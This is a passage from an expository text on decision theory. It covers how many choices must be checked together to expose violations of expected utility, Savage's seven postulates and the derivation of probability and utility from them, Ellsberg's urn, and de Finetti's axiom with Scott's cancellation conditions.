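where the choices with zero weight have been left out and k remain. The entries of each Dᵢ sum to zero, because the probabilities in Pᵢ and in Qᵢ both sum to 1. The differences therefore lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

If k is greater than n, at least one choice is superfluous. Set Dₖ aside. At least n differences are left, which is too many to be linearly independent in n − 1 dimensions, so there are numbers μ₁, …, μₖ₋₁, not all zero, with

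μ₁D₁ + … + μₖ₋₁Dₖ₋₁ = 0.

Reversing all the signs if necessary, we can assume at least one μᵢ is positive. We subtract s·μᵢ from each λᵢ except λₖ, and increase s from zero until a weight first reaches zero. The weighted sum of the differences is still zero, no weight is negative, and λₖ is still positive. After rescaling, the weights show that a smaller set of choices is contradictory. Repeating this step reduces the number of choices to n or fewer, so every contradictory record contains a contradictory set of at most n choices.

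With two outcomes, pairwise consistency is enough, because each choice reveals only which outcome is better, so any inconsistency shows up as two choices that disagree. With three outcomes it isn't enough, as the dinners show, and the same example works with more outcomes if the extra ones never appear in the record. In general, n can't be lowered. Suppose a person chooses o₁ over o₂, o₂ over o₃, and so on up to oₙ over o₁. Any n − 1 of these choices fit a simple ranking, but all n together form a cycle. So there is no fixed number of choices that is enough to check together for all finite records.

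### Utilities built from features

The number of outcomes may be huge while the utility has a simple form. Suppose a commuter's utility for a journey is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its duration and its price:

u(o) = w₁·f₁(o) + … + w_d·f_d(o).

Only the d weights are unknown. The expected utility of P minus that of Q depends only on the difference between their average features, a list of d numbers. The same derivation applies, except that these numbers need not sum to zero, so the differences can fill all d dimensions and the bound becomes d + 1. Lim and Strzalecki do not state this version, but it follows from Helly's theorem in the same way as theirs. For the commuter, checking every set of three choices is enough, however many journeys there are.

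The bound for n outcomes is the special case in which one outcome has utility zero and each of the others has its own feature, so d = n − 1.

Checking the commuter's choices two at a time is not always enough. Suppose she picks the longer of two journeys that differ only in duration, by one unit, and the more expensive of two that differ only in price, by one unit. In a third pair, she picks the journey that is one unit shorter and one unit cheaper. These choices require w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0, respectively. Any two of these inequalities can hold together, but all three cannot.

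Both bounds limit how large the smallest contradiction can be, but they do not provide a method for finding it. Twenty choices over five outcomes contain 15,504 sets of five choices, and a single linear program checks them all at once.

### Records that cannot fail

A record of choices can fit expected utility just because no choices could have violated it. Some experimenters draw their lotteries, including the prizes, at random so as not to favour any theory. Lim and Strzalecki show that if the prizes come from a continuous distribution, the record fits expected utility with probability one, whatever the participants choose. This is because no prize appears twice, so one can assign utility 1 to every prize in a chosen lottery and 0 to every prize in a rejected one.

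Real experiments round their prizes, so the same prize can appear in several questions, but this hardly helps. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, Lim and Strzalecki found 4,741 people who had answered at least two suitable questions. They took each person's more frequent answer over five repetitions. No pattern of answers from any of these people could have contradicted expected utility. If the analyst also requires that more money has a higher utility, which adds a few inequalities to the program, 2,035 of them could have failed and 414 did. If the utility must also be concave, 4,335 could have failed and 1,791 did. Most of them had answered only two or three suitable questions, so these results are weak evidence of how each person would do on a longer record. Without these added requirements, a test of expected utility has to use the same outcomes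 repeatedly, as Allais did.

Errors cause the opposite problem, because a single mistake can make a record fail. In the common ratio choices, the difference in expected utility is four times as large when $3,000 is certain as when every chance of winning is cut to a quarter, so errors should be rarer in the first choice. Lim and Strzalecki propose replacing the 80% chance of $4,000 with a lottery that pays $4,000 with probability 20%, $3,000 with 75% and nothing with 5%, which makes the difference the same in both choices. If people maximise expected utility and the errors have the same distribution in both, they should take the riskier lottery equally often. Clearly different rates would therefore count against expected utility, because errors alone would not explain them. Equal rates would be less informative, since some other theories also predict them for particular parameter values.

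The bound of n also fails when the record gives only the percentage of a group that picked each lottery, and members may have different utility functions. Lim and Strzalecki construct five choices over three outcomes, in which either a third or two thirds of the group pick a given lottery. According to their results, any four of the five percentages fit some mix of utility functions in the group, but all five together do not. For a single person's choices over three outcomes, checking every set of three choices would have been enough.

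### When all the comparisons are available

Recording more choices can reduce the number that must be checked together. If a record has a strict choice for every pair of sure options, checking three options at a time is enough to tell whether it contains a cycle, however many options there are. Suppose such a record contains a cycle of more than three options: a₁ over a₂, a₂ over a₃, and so on back to a₁. If the person chose a₃ over a₁, then a₁, a₂ and a₃ form a cycle of three. If she chose a₁ over a₃, dropping a₂ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

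For lotteries this isn't enough. The diner could rank her four lotteries in the order ½x + ½z, y, ½x + ½y, ½y + ½z. Every pair now has a strict choice and there is no cycle of any length, but no utility function fits because her choices still include the original three. The record lacks comparisons between mixtures.

The weights from the separation test tell the observer which mixtures to ask about. Let M be the average of the lotteries she chose, with 1/6 on fish, 2/3 on pasta and 1/6 on steak. Replace the chosen lotteries in this average by the rejected ones, one at a time. Replacing the fish-or-steak toss with pasta gives pasta for certain. Replacing a third of the pasta with the pasta-or-fish toss gives a lottery N, with 1/6 on fish and 5/6 on pasta. Replacing another third of the pasta with the pasta-or-steak toss gives M again. Independence requires each replacement to make the lottery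 worse:

| Recorded choice (weight ⅓) | Mixed with (weight ⅔) | Required preference |
|---|---|---|
| ½x + ½z over y | y | M over y |
| y over ½x + ½y | y | y over N |
| y over ½y + ½z | ¼x + ¾y | N over M |

The observer now asks her to compare M with y, y with N, and N with M. If any answer differs from the table, two comparisons, that answer and the recorded choice in the same row, are enough to show a violation of independence. If all three answers agree with the table, she prefers M to y, y to N, and N to M, which is a cycle of three.

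The same construction works for any contradictory record. A contradiction among k choices becomes a cycle of at most k mixtures, unless one of the diner's new answers violates independence. Once she has compared all those mixtures with one another, any cycle longer than three contains a cycle of three. Apart from continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed only axioms about two or three comparisons at a time because they assumed preferences over every lottery, including ones the diner had not been offered, such as N, a five-in-six chance of pasta and otherwise fish.

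## How does Savage derive both probability and utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, so an observer can ask the diner about a five-in-six chance of pasta. Someone buying a house or betting on a horse rarely has such probabilities. Savage started from preferences between acts and derived both probabilities and utilities from them. A person's bets show which events she finds more likely. If there are enough events, this ranking determines a probability for each, and every act then amounts to a lottery.

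### The seven postulates

In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the axioms postulates and numbers them P1 to P7. To state them, we write fEh for the act that has the outcomes of f in the states of event E and the outcomes of h in all other states. A single outcome x also stands for the *constant act* that yields x in every state. So xEy is a bet that gives x if E happens and y if it doesn't.

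**P1.** The preferences ≽ over acts are complete and transitive.

In Savage's example, a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer, so by transitivity he also prefers the swim to the beer. As with lotteries, one comparison can expose a failure of completeness, and three can expose a failure of transitivity. But observing all three takes some care, because once the man has chosen the swim, his choice between a shower and a beer becomes a choice between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. To avoid this problem, the statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three options and then receive the higher-ranked of two picked at random.

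**P2.** For all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

This is the sure-thing principle, and two comparisons can expose a violation. Since the choice of h makes no difference, we can define preferring f to g *given E* as preferring fEh to gEh. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He concludes that he should buy it. As Pawitan and Lee point out, he compares only two acts, whereas P2 involves four. But his conclusion follows from P2 and transitivity. Let f be buying, g not buying and E a Republican win. Given E he prefers f, so f ≽ gEf. Given a Democratic win he also prefers f, so gEf ≽ g. Therefore f ≽ g.

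**P3.** If E is not null, then for all outcomes x and y and every act h, xEh ≽ yEh if and only if x ≽ y.

An event is *null* if the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that event. P3 means that learning that a non-null event E has happened cannot change how she ranks outcomes. Savage considers someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage answers that the outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. She ranks those experiences the same way wherever the picnic takes place. Two comparisons can show that E reverses a preference. To show that E turns a strict preference into indifference, in violation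 of P3, an observer needs a third comparison to establish that E is not null.

**P4.** If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then for all events A and B, xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

In other words, the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. Savage imagines a man who is about to break a brown egg and a white egg. An experimenter offers him a dollar if he names one of them and it is good. The experimenter will replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so only the dollar is at stake. If he names the brown egg when the prize is a dollar, P4 requires him not to prefer the white one when the prize is a penny. Showing a violation takes four comparisons, two between the bets and two to establish which outcome is better in each, because any three of them fit some expected-utility function. If an analyst assumes that more money is better, the two comparisons between bets are enough.

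**P5.** There are outcomes x and y with x ≻ y.

P5 excludes only people who are indifferent among all outcomes, so a single strict preference, such as for being dry over being wet, confirms it.

**P6.** If f ≻ g, then for every outcome x there is a partition of the states into finitely many events such that, for each event E in it, xEf ≻ g and f ≻ xEg.

Suppose someone prefers a free lunch to a free coffee, and let x be the loss of her house. P6 requires that she can divide the states so finely, for instance by the results of a long enough series of coin tosses, that she would still choose the lunch if one particular series of results meant losing the house. So she must not consider any outcome so terrible that she would reject every chance of it, however small. There must also be enough events to divide the states this finely, which is a richness condition. The umbrella problem fails this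 condition because its two states can't be divided into more than two events. When there are infinitely many states, no finite record of choices can refute P6, because a finer partition might always succeed.

Pawitan and Lee also read the Allais choices as a conflict with P6, because changing the prize on one ticket in a hundred reverses a preference. They concede that the choices conflict only with the spirit of P6. The postulate requires just that some partition be fine enough, and a hundred tickets may be too few.

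**P7.** If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with ≼ in place of ≽.

Here g(s) stands for the constant act that always yields what g yields in state s. If the walker likes a bet at least as much as every prize in a raffle, she must like it at least as much as a ticket for the raffle. When g has finitely many outcomes, P7 follows from P1, P2 and P3. When g has infinitely many, an observer may need infinitely many comparisons to establish that f is at least as good as every outcome, so a finite record cannot refute P7 either.

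### From bets to a ranking of events

Savage defines event A as at least as likely as event B if, for outcomes x ≻ y, the person finds xAy at least as good as xBy. P5 guarantees that such outcomes exist, and P4 guarantees that every such pair gives the same ranking of A and B.

The resulting ranking of events is a *comparative probability*. It is complete and transitive, no event is less likely than the impossible one, and the set of all states is strictly more likely than the impossible event. It also has a property that resembles addition. If C overlaps with neither A nor B, then

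A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, writes out the proof using P2. If C happens, the bets on "A or C" and "B or C" both pay the prize, and neither the bet on A nor the bet on B does. In all other states, the two pairs of bets are identical. Savage describes C as a consolation prize that should not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

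These properties resemble the laws of probability, but when there are finitely many states, a ranking can have all of them even though no probability measure matches it. Savage needs P6 to derive numerical probabilities from the ranking.

### Counting nearly equal events

Applied to bets, P6 implies that if A is more likely than B, the states can be partitioned into events such that B combined with any one of them is still less likely than A. Savage justifies this by imagining that a person tosses a coin of her choice. If she tosses it enough times, she would rather bet on A than on "B or this particular sequence of heads and tails", whichever sequence is named. She need not think that all sequences are equally likely.

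Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, break this condition into two parts. The ranking is *fine* if, for every event that isn't null, we can cut the states into finitely many pieces that are all less likely than it. It is *tight* if, whenever A is more likely than B, we can add something to B that makes it more likely but still less likely than A. Savage gives examples of rankings with only one of these properties, in which the states are the points on two lines, each of length 1. Someone who compares events by their length on the first line, and uses the second line only to break ties, has a ranking that is tight but not fine. Any finite division of the states has a piece that contains some length of the first line, and she ranks that piece as more likely than the whole second line. If she compares total length and uses the first line to break ties,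 her ranking is fine but not tight. Both lines then have probability ½, although she would rather bet on the first.

If a ranking is both fine and tight, Savage can divide any event that isn't null into two equally likely parts. He first splits the event into two parts and a remainder, so that neither part is more likely than the other part and the remainder together. He then distributes at least half of the remainder between the two parts so that this condition still holds, and repeats the step. After infinitely many steps, the remainder is null and the two parts are equally likely. Dividing each part in the same way gives 4 equally likely events, then 8, and so on.

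To measure probabilities, he needs only an *almost uniform* partition, in which any r + 1 pieces together are at least as likely as any r. Suppose it has n pieces and some probability agrees with the ranking. The r least likely pieces then have a total probability of at least (r − 1)/n, and the r most likely ones at most (r + 1)/n. Take an event B and let k be the largest number for which some k pieces together are no more likely than B. It follows that

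(k − 1)/n ≤ P(B) ≤ (k + 2)/n.

For example, suppose the walker regards the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as an almost uniform partition, and that k is 614 for rain. Her probability of rain must then lie between 613/1,024 and 616/1,024, or about 0.599 and 0.602. With twenty tosses the interval is roughly a thousand times narrower. As n grows, k/n approaches a limit, and Savage defines P(B) as that limit. No other probability can agree with her ranking, since it would have to satisfy the same bounds. If two events don't overlap, the count for their union equals the sum of their counts to within a few pieces, which make no difference in the limit, so their probabilities add up too.

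The construction also shows that, for any event A and any ρ between 0 and 1, A contains an event with probability ρ·P(A). Savage uses these events to derive utility.

### From acts to lotteries

Suppose A and B are equally likely events that don't overlap, and an act f yields x in A and y in B. Swapping the two outcomes leaves the act as good as before. If f yields y everywhere else, this is true by definition, because f is then a bet on A and the swapped act is an equally good bet on B. By P2, it remains true whatever f yields elsewhere. By cutting events into equally likely pieces and swapping outcomes between them, we can turn any act with finitely many outcomes into any other act that gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The person must therefore be indifferent between the two acts, so preferences among such acts depend only on the lottery each one gives.

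Independence also comes from P2. Suppose f ≽ g, and we want to mix each with h, giving h a weight of ⅔. We divide the states into three equally likely events such that f's lottery is the same given each event, and so is g's. By the swapping argument, the preference between f and g must also be the same given each event. It must be f ≽ g, because if it were g ≻ f, the businessman's reasoning would make g better overall. We then replace both f and g with h in two of the events, which produces the two mixtures. By P2, this doesn't affect the preference. Savage uses P6 to extend the result to all other proportions and to derive continuity. The preferences over lotteries then satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and their theorem supplies the utilities.

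### What P7 adds

So far, the acts have had finitely many outcomes. P1 to P6 do not ensure that expected utility describes preferences between acts with infinitely many outcomes, such as a bet that pays a dollar for each coin toss until the first head.

Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, adapt an example of Savage's in which it does not. The states and the outcomes are the positive integers. The even numbers have probability ½, the multiples of three have probability ⅓, and so on. Each single integer has probability zero because, for every n, it belongs to an event of probability 1/n. This is possible because Savage's probabilities only have to be *finitely additive*, which means they add up for any finite number of separate events but not necessarily for infinitely many. The value of an act is the limit, as m grows, of the probability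 that its outcome is at least m, minus the probability that its outcome is 1.

Suppose act g yields the number s in every state s, and act f yields s in even states and 2 in odd states. Then g has the value 1 and f has the value ½, while every constant act has a value of 0 or −1. The person therefore prefers g to f despite preferring f to every outcome g can yield, a pattern that P7 rules out.

Utility must therefore be bounded. Suppose it has no upper limit. We can then find better and better outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let an act f yield them with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The first n outcomes alone contribute at least n to the expected utility of f, and by P7 the remaining outcomes make f no worse than if x₁ replaced them. Since n can be arbitrarily large, f is at least as good as any single outcome. Replacing x₁ with x₂ in f gives a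 new act that is strictly better by P3. But f is at least as good as each outcome of the new act, so by P7 it is at least as good as the new act itself, which is a contradiction. The same argument in reverse shows that utility must also have a lower limit.

Savage's theorem, in the form Harju and colleagues take from Fishburn, is that preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a finitely additive probability P and a bounded, nonconstant utility function u such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. P is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Fishburn's version of P7 applies only if f is strictly better than every outcome of g. Wakker (2020) proves in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7* that this version is equivalent to Savage's, given P1, P2 and P6.

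### Impossible acts

Savage's use of constant acts causes a difficulty that does not appear in any postulate. In another of his examples, a man is finishing an omelet for which his wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. He wonders whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The theory includes a constant act that yields a good six-egg omelet in every state, so the man must have preferences about making one from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu object that he must not only imagine such a miracle but also weigh it against real options.

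Savage's answer to the picnic problem is to describe outcomes in more detail. This makes P3 more plausible, because a refreshing swim is good in any state, but it also makes more constant acts impossible, because a more detailed outcome can occur in fewer states. Gaifman and Liu prove that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, two constant acts that are not equally good are enough. Expected utility then covers every outcome that some available act yields in a non-null event.

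Gaifman and Liu also remove Savage's requirement that the events form a *σ-algebra*, a collection that contains the union of any infinite sequence of its members. Savage needs this because his method of halving an event joins infinitely many pieces into one. He admitted that the requirement may look peculiar in a theory whose probabilities have to add up only for finitely many disjoint events. Gaifman and Liu keep P6 but replace his method with one that divides many events at once and controls the remainders. They therefore need only an *algebra*, a collection that contains the complements and finite unions of its members. The probabilities may then skip some numbers between 0 and 1, but they come arbitrarily close to every number in that range.

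### Replacing P6

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, separate the two demands that P6 combines. They consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with these conditions:

- **Archimedean condition:** there is no infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that aren't null.
- **Solvability:** suppose x ≻ y, and g is better than yBf but worse than xBf. Then we can divide B into two events such that the act that yields x in one, y in the other and the outcomes of f elsewhere is exactly as good as g.

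The Archimedean condition is necessary for any expected-utility representation, since infinitely many separate events cannot all have the same positive probability. Solvability is the richness condition. If a gamble is worse than g when it yields y throughout B and better than g when it yields x throughout B, then B can be divided so that yielding x on one part and y on the rest makes the gamble exactly as good as g. They prove that if solvability holds on an algebra of events, preferences have an expected-utility representation if and only if the preferences satisfy P1 to P5 and the Archimedean condition. The probability is again unique, and utility is an interval scale.

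The proof measures probability as one measures length with a rod, using a small event A as the rod. Solvability lets us find a copy of A, meaning an equally likely event, inside any more likely event. We keep removing copies from the remaining states until, as the Archimedean condition guarantees, we have n copies (including A itself) and a remainder that is less likely than A. Each copy then has a probability above 1/(n + 1) and at most 1/n. An event at least as likely as k copies but less likely than k + 1 has a probability between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. Choosing a less likely A narrows this interval. If A cannot be made arbitrarily unlikely, there is a least likely non-null event, and the states consist of finitely many equally likely copies of it, apart from null events.

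When there are arbitrarily small rods, Abdellaoui and Wakker derive utility without first turning acts into lotteries. They fix two outcomes M ≻ m. For any outcome x between them, solvability supplies an event such that getting M if it happens and m otherwise is exactly as good as x. The probability of this event is u(x). Solvability also ensures that any event A that isn't null has a part such that getting M on that part and m on the rest of A is exactly as good as getting x throughout A. By dividing the states into copies of A, they show that this part has a share u(x) of A's probability. They then replace the outcomes of an act one by one, as in the proof for lotteries, until it yields only M and m. The probability of M is now the act's expected utility. To cover outcomes better than M or worse than m, they start with a wider pair.

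The first of two examples that satisfy these conditions but not Savage's has n equally likely states, such as the six faces of a die, and two outcomes, one good and one bad. P6 fails because only the impossible event is less likely than a single face. Solvability holds because two bets always differ by a whole number of faces. With three outcomes, solvability fails. Suppose the prizes are $0, $1 and $2, and compare a bet that pays $1 on a six with one that pays nothing. Raising the second bet's payment on a six to $2 makes it better than the first. Making them equally good would require paying $2 on only part of the event "six", but a single face can't be divided. So the theorem covers some finite sets of states, but only when every outcome is as good as one of two.

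Their other example uses only rational numbers. The states are the rational numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The events are finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints, and an interval's probability is its length. The outcomes are also rational numbers, and each is its own utility. Every probability is rational, so no event has probability 1/√2, which Savage's construction would supply. Solvability still holds because, to match g, the act must yield x instead of y on an event whose length is a difference in expected utility divided by x − y. Both of these quantities are rational, so the length is too.

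### One postulate too many

One of Savage's seven postulates, P3, follows from the others, though economists and statisticians taught all seven for more than sixty years without noticing this. Hartmann (2020) proved it in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*. That paper misstated P5 and P6, and Frahm and Hartmann (2023) corrected them in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, but the proof uses neither postulate.

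P3 follows from P1, P2, P4 and P7. Suppose a person prefers x to y, but prefers y given some event E. Then she prefers the act that yields y in E and x elsewhere to x for certain. But x is at least as good as either outcome of that act, so this contradicts P7. For the same reason, two equally good outcomes must remain equally good given E. The other way to violate P3 is to be indifferent between x and y given E, although x ≻ y and E is not null. By P4, a bet on E is then worthless to her whatever the prize, so all outcomes are equally good given E. By P7, all acts are then equally good given E, so E is null, a contradiction.

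Abdellaoui and Wakker stress that P3 is redundant only in the full theory. When there are finitely many outcomes, one normally leaves out P7 and then needs P3. Suppose someone calculates expected utilities with a weight of 1.2 on dry weather and −0.2 on rain, spreading each weight evenly over finely divided events. Her preferences satisfy P1, P2, P4, P5 and P6, but she prefers to get the worse outcome if it rains, which violates P3.

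Harju and colleagues prove that none of the remaining six postulates follows from the others. For each one they construct preferences that violate it and satisfy the rest, including P3. All their examples use the integers as states and outcomes, with the probabilities described above. Apart from the one for P7, they are:

| Violated | Preferences |
|---|---|
| P1 | She prefers an act only if it lowers the probability of outcome 1 by more than ¾. |
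| P2 | Outcome 1 is worth 0, outcome 2 is worth 2 and higher outcomes are worth 5, but she adds the probability of whichever of these three results is most likely. |
| P4 | Outcome 1 is worth 0 and outcomes above 2 are worth 3, but outcome 2 is worth 1 in odd states and 2 in even ones. |
| P5 | She is indifferent between all acts. |
| P6 | She cares only about the outcome in state 1, and prefers higher numbers. |

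In the example for P1, three acts that yield outcome 1 with probabilities 1, ½ and 0 are enough to show the violation. The decision-maker is indifferent between the first and second acts and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first.

### Ellsberg's urn

P2 does most of the work in Savage's proof, and it is also the postulate that Daniel Ellsberg challenged in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the bets are as follows:

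| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II, because they know that 30 balls are red, while there may be no black balls. They also prefer IV to III, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

These two comparisons violate P2. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. If the ball is not yellow, I is identical to III and II to IV. So P2 requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV. No probabilities fit these choices, whatever the utility of money, because choosing I over II requires P(red) > P(black), while choosing IV over III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). The bettor at the horse race made the same pair of choices, but here there is an obvious reason for them.

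Experimenters have found this pattern many times, although many people do not show it and its frequency depends on the design. As with the Allais choices, a raw percentage is hard to interpret because some people may answer at random. Others may consider all three colours equally likely, which makes them indifferent in both choices, so they can pick I and IV without violating expected utility. An experimenter can break this indifference by raising the prizes for II and III to $101. Anyone who prefers more money to less and still chooses I and IV then violates expected utility.

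Theorists of *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, consider the common choices reasonable. The information about the urn doesn't single out one probability for black, so a person may take all the values from 0 to ⅔ seriously and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That chance is ⅓ for bet I, 0 for II, ⅓ for III and ⅔ for IV, which yields the common choices. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule of this kind in 1989. On this view, the prize for yellow matters to a choice between red and black because, combined with a prize for black, it turns an unknown chance into a known one. Allais similarly argued that the parts of a lottery can complement one another.

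Savage's theory does not allow for this kind of caution. He points out that optimism and pessimism play no role in a person's judgments of probability. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with a single probability, can also argue that suspicion does not justify the common choices. Someone who fears that the urn contains few black balls should choose I, but she must then expect many yellow ones and should also choose III. Only a person who believes that the contents might change between the two choices can consistently choose I and IV.

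Savage himself made the common choices when Allais presented him with the lotteries. According to Pawitan and Lee, he then reversed one choice and described this as correcting an error. They note that P2 did not determine which of the two he should reverse.

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg with a coin toss. Suppose a person who prefers I to II and IV to III must choose between two packages. The first gives her bet I if a fair coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails. The second gives her II on heads and III on tails. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, she prefers the bet in the first package. But whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance of $100. Raiffa concluded that her preferences must be mistaken.

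Someone who judges bets by their lowest chance of winning can accept the calculation and be indifferent between the packages. She prefers the first package given heads and given tails, but she denies that she must therefore prefer it before the toss, because the coin removes the uncertainty about the urn that made her prefer I and IV. That inference relies on the sure-thing principle, which the businessman applied to an election, so Raiffa's argument will persuade only people who already accept the principle for the coin.

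## Why is checking comparisons two at a time not enough with finitely many states?

Savage derived probabilities from a ranking of events by dividing the states into ever smaller pieces. A race between five horses has only five states, one for each possible winner, and they can't be divided. We can still ask whether any probability fits a bettor's judgments about which events are more likely.

### De Finetti's axiom

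Write A ≽ B if she finds event A at least as likely as event B, and A ≻ B if she finds it more likely. If some probability fits her ranking, the ranking is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below the impossible one. It also has the property that Savage derived from P2, which is called *de Finetti's axiom*. If C overlaps with neither A nor B, then

A ≽ B if and only if "A or C" ≽ "B or C".

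Adding C simply adds P(C) to both sides. Two comparisons can expose a violation.

In 1931 Bruno de Finetti asked whether these conditions guarantee a probability. For rankings without ties, they do with up to four states, but not with five or more. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, trace this answer to a 1959 paper by Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg.

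### A ranking of five horses

Call the horses a, b, c, d and e, and write ac for the event that a or c wins. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives a version of the 1959 counterexample. From the impossible event ∅ upwards, the ranking begins

∅ ≺ a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ ab ≺ ac ≺ d ≺ ad ≺ bc ≺ e ≺ abc ≺ bd ≺ cd ≺ ae ≺ abd ≺ be ≺ acd ≺ …

De Finetti's axiom determines the rest. If B is more likely than A, then "not A" must be more likely than "not B", so the upper half mirrors the lower half. The ranking contains these four comparisons:

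- d ≻ ac
- bc ≻ ad
- ae ≻ cd
- acd ≻ be

Horses a, c and d each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and b and e appear once on each side. Under any probability P, the probabilities of the four events on the left therefore add up to the same total as those on the right, namely 2P(a) + P(b) + 2P(c) + 2P(d) + P(e). But a probability that fitted all four comparisons would make the left total higher, so no probability fits them all.

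Any three of the four are compatible. The weights below become probabilities when divided by their sum:

| Comparison left out | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≻ ac | 20 | 38 | 50 | 67 | 98 |
| bc ≻ ad | 20 | 38 | 50 | 71 | 102 |
| ae ≻ cd | 20 | 42 | 50 | 71 | 98 |
| acd ≻ be | 20 | 42 | 50 | 71 | 102 |

In the last row, for example, d exceeds ac by 71 to 70, bc exceeds ad by 92 to 91, and ae exceeds cd by 122 to 121. But acd is less than be, by 141 to 144.

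Each row also reproduces the rest of the ranking, except for comparisons that add the same horses to both sides of the comparison it leaves out. Any three comparisons in the ranking involve at most three of the four that together conflict, so at least one row fits them. The ranking is therefore threefold consistent, and an observer has to examine four comparisons together to find the contradiction.

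### Why the axiom misses the contradiction

The full ranking obeys de Finetti's axiom, which we can check by giving the horses the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10. Ranking events by total weight matches the bettor's ranking, except that it leaves some ties, which she breaks. For example, d and ac both weigh 7, and bc and ad both weigh 9. Removing any horses that two tied events share always leaves one of the four pairs above, and she breaks that tie the same way every time. Adding a horse to both sides of a comparison changes neither the difference in weight nor the way she breaks a tie, so the axiom holds. Her ranking is also transitive, because breaking ties cannot create a cycle when no three events have the same weight.

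Adding the comparisons in pairs shows what the axiom overlooks. The first two give

P(d) + P(b) + P(c) > 2P(a) + P(c) + P(d),

so b must be more than twice as likely as a. The last two give

2P(a) + P(c) + P(d) + P(e) > P(b) + P(c) + P(d) + P(e),

so b must be less than twice as likely as a. These conclusions contradict each other, but neither is a comparison of two events, because an event cannot contain the same horse twice. De Finetti's axiom and transitivity only connect comparisons between events, so they never bring the two conclusions together.

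Slinko translates such comparisons into gambles. A bettor who finds d more likely than ac should accept a gamble that pays her $1 if d wins and costs her $1 if a or c wins. If she accepts one such gamble for each of the four comparisons, her gains and losses cancel whichever horse wins. If she also pays a cent for each gamble, she loses four cents for certain.

Without fees, nobody can combine gambles she accepts into a sure loss. Under the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, each of these gambles has an expected value of at least zero, while a sure loss would have a negative expected value. Slinko calls a ranking *almost representable* if some probability agrees with it, except that the probability may assign equal values to events that the ranking places at different levels. He reports that a ranking is almost representable exactly when no combination of its gambles loses money in every state.

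Conder and Slinko used a computer to list the rankings without ties that obey de Finetti's axiom, treating rankings that differ only in the names of the states as the same. With five states there are 546 rankings. No probability represents 30 of them, though all 30 are almost representable. With six states there are 169,444, and no probability represents 45,257 of them (about 27%). Of these, 5,202 are not even almost representable, so someone who accepted all the gambles that such a ranking favors could lose money in every state. Adding one state therefore makes the axiom a much weaker guarantee, although these figures count possible rankings and don't measure how likely people are to have them.

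### Scott's theorem

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found conditions that are sufficient for any finite number of states, and Dana Scott put them in their usual form in 1964. Call two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, *balanced* if every state belongs to as many of the A's as of the B's. An event may appear in a list more than once. As Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, state the theorem, some probability fits a ranking of all events over finitely many states if and only if:

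- the ranking is complete and transitive;
- every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the set of all states is more likely than it;
- for every m and all balanced lists of length m, if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i below m, then Bₘ ≽ Aₘ.

The last line is an infinite sequence of *cancellation conditions*, one for each m. They are necessary because balanced lists have the same total probability, so the A's cannot be at least as likely in every position and more likely in one. The condition for m = 2 includes de Finetti's axiom. The list containing "A or C" and B balances the list containing "B or C" and A, so if "A or C" ≽ "B or C", then A ≽ B. For m = 3, the lists A, B, C and B, C, A give transitivity. The five-horse ranking violates the condition for m = 4.

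The proof that the conditions are sufficient represents each event as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each state the event contains. Each comparison then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities, and the separation argument used for lotteries completes the proof.

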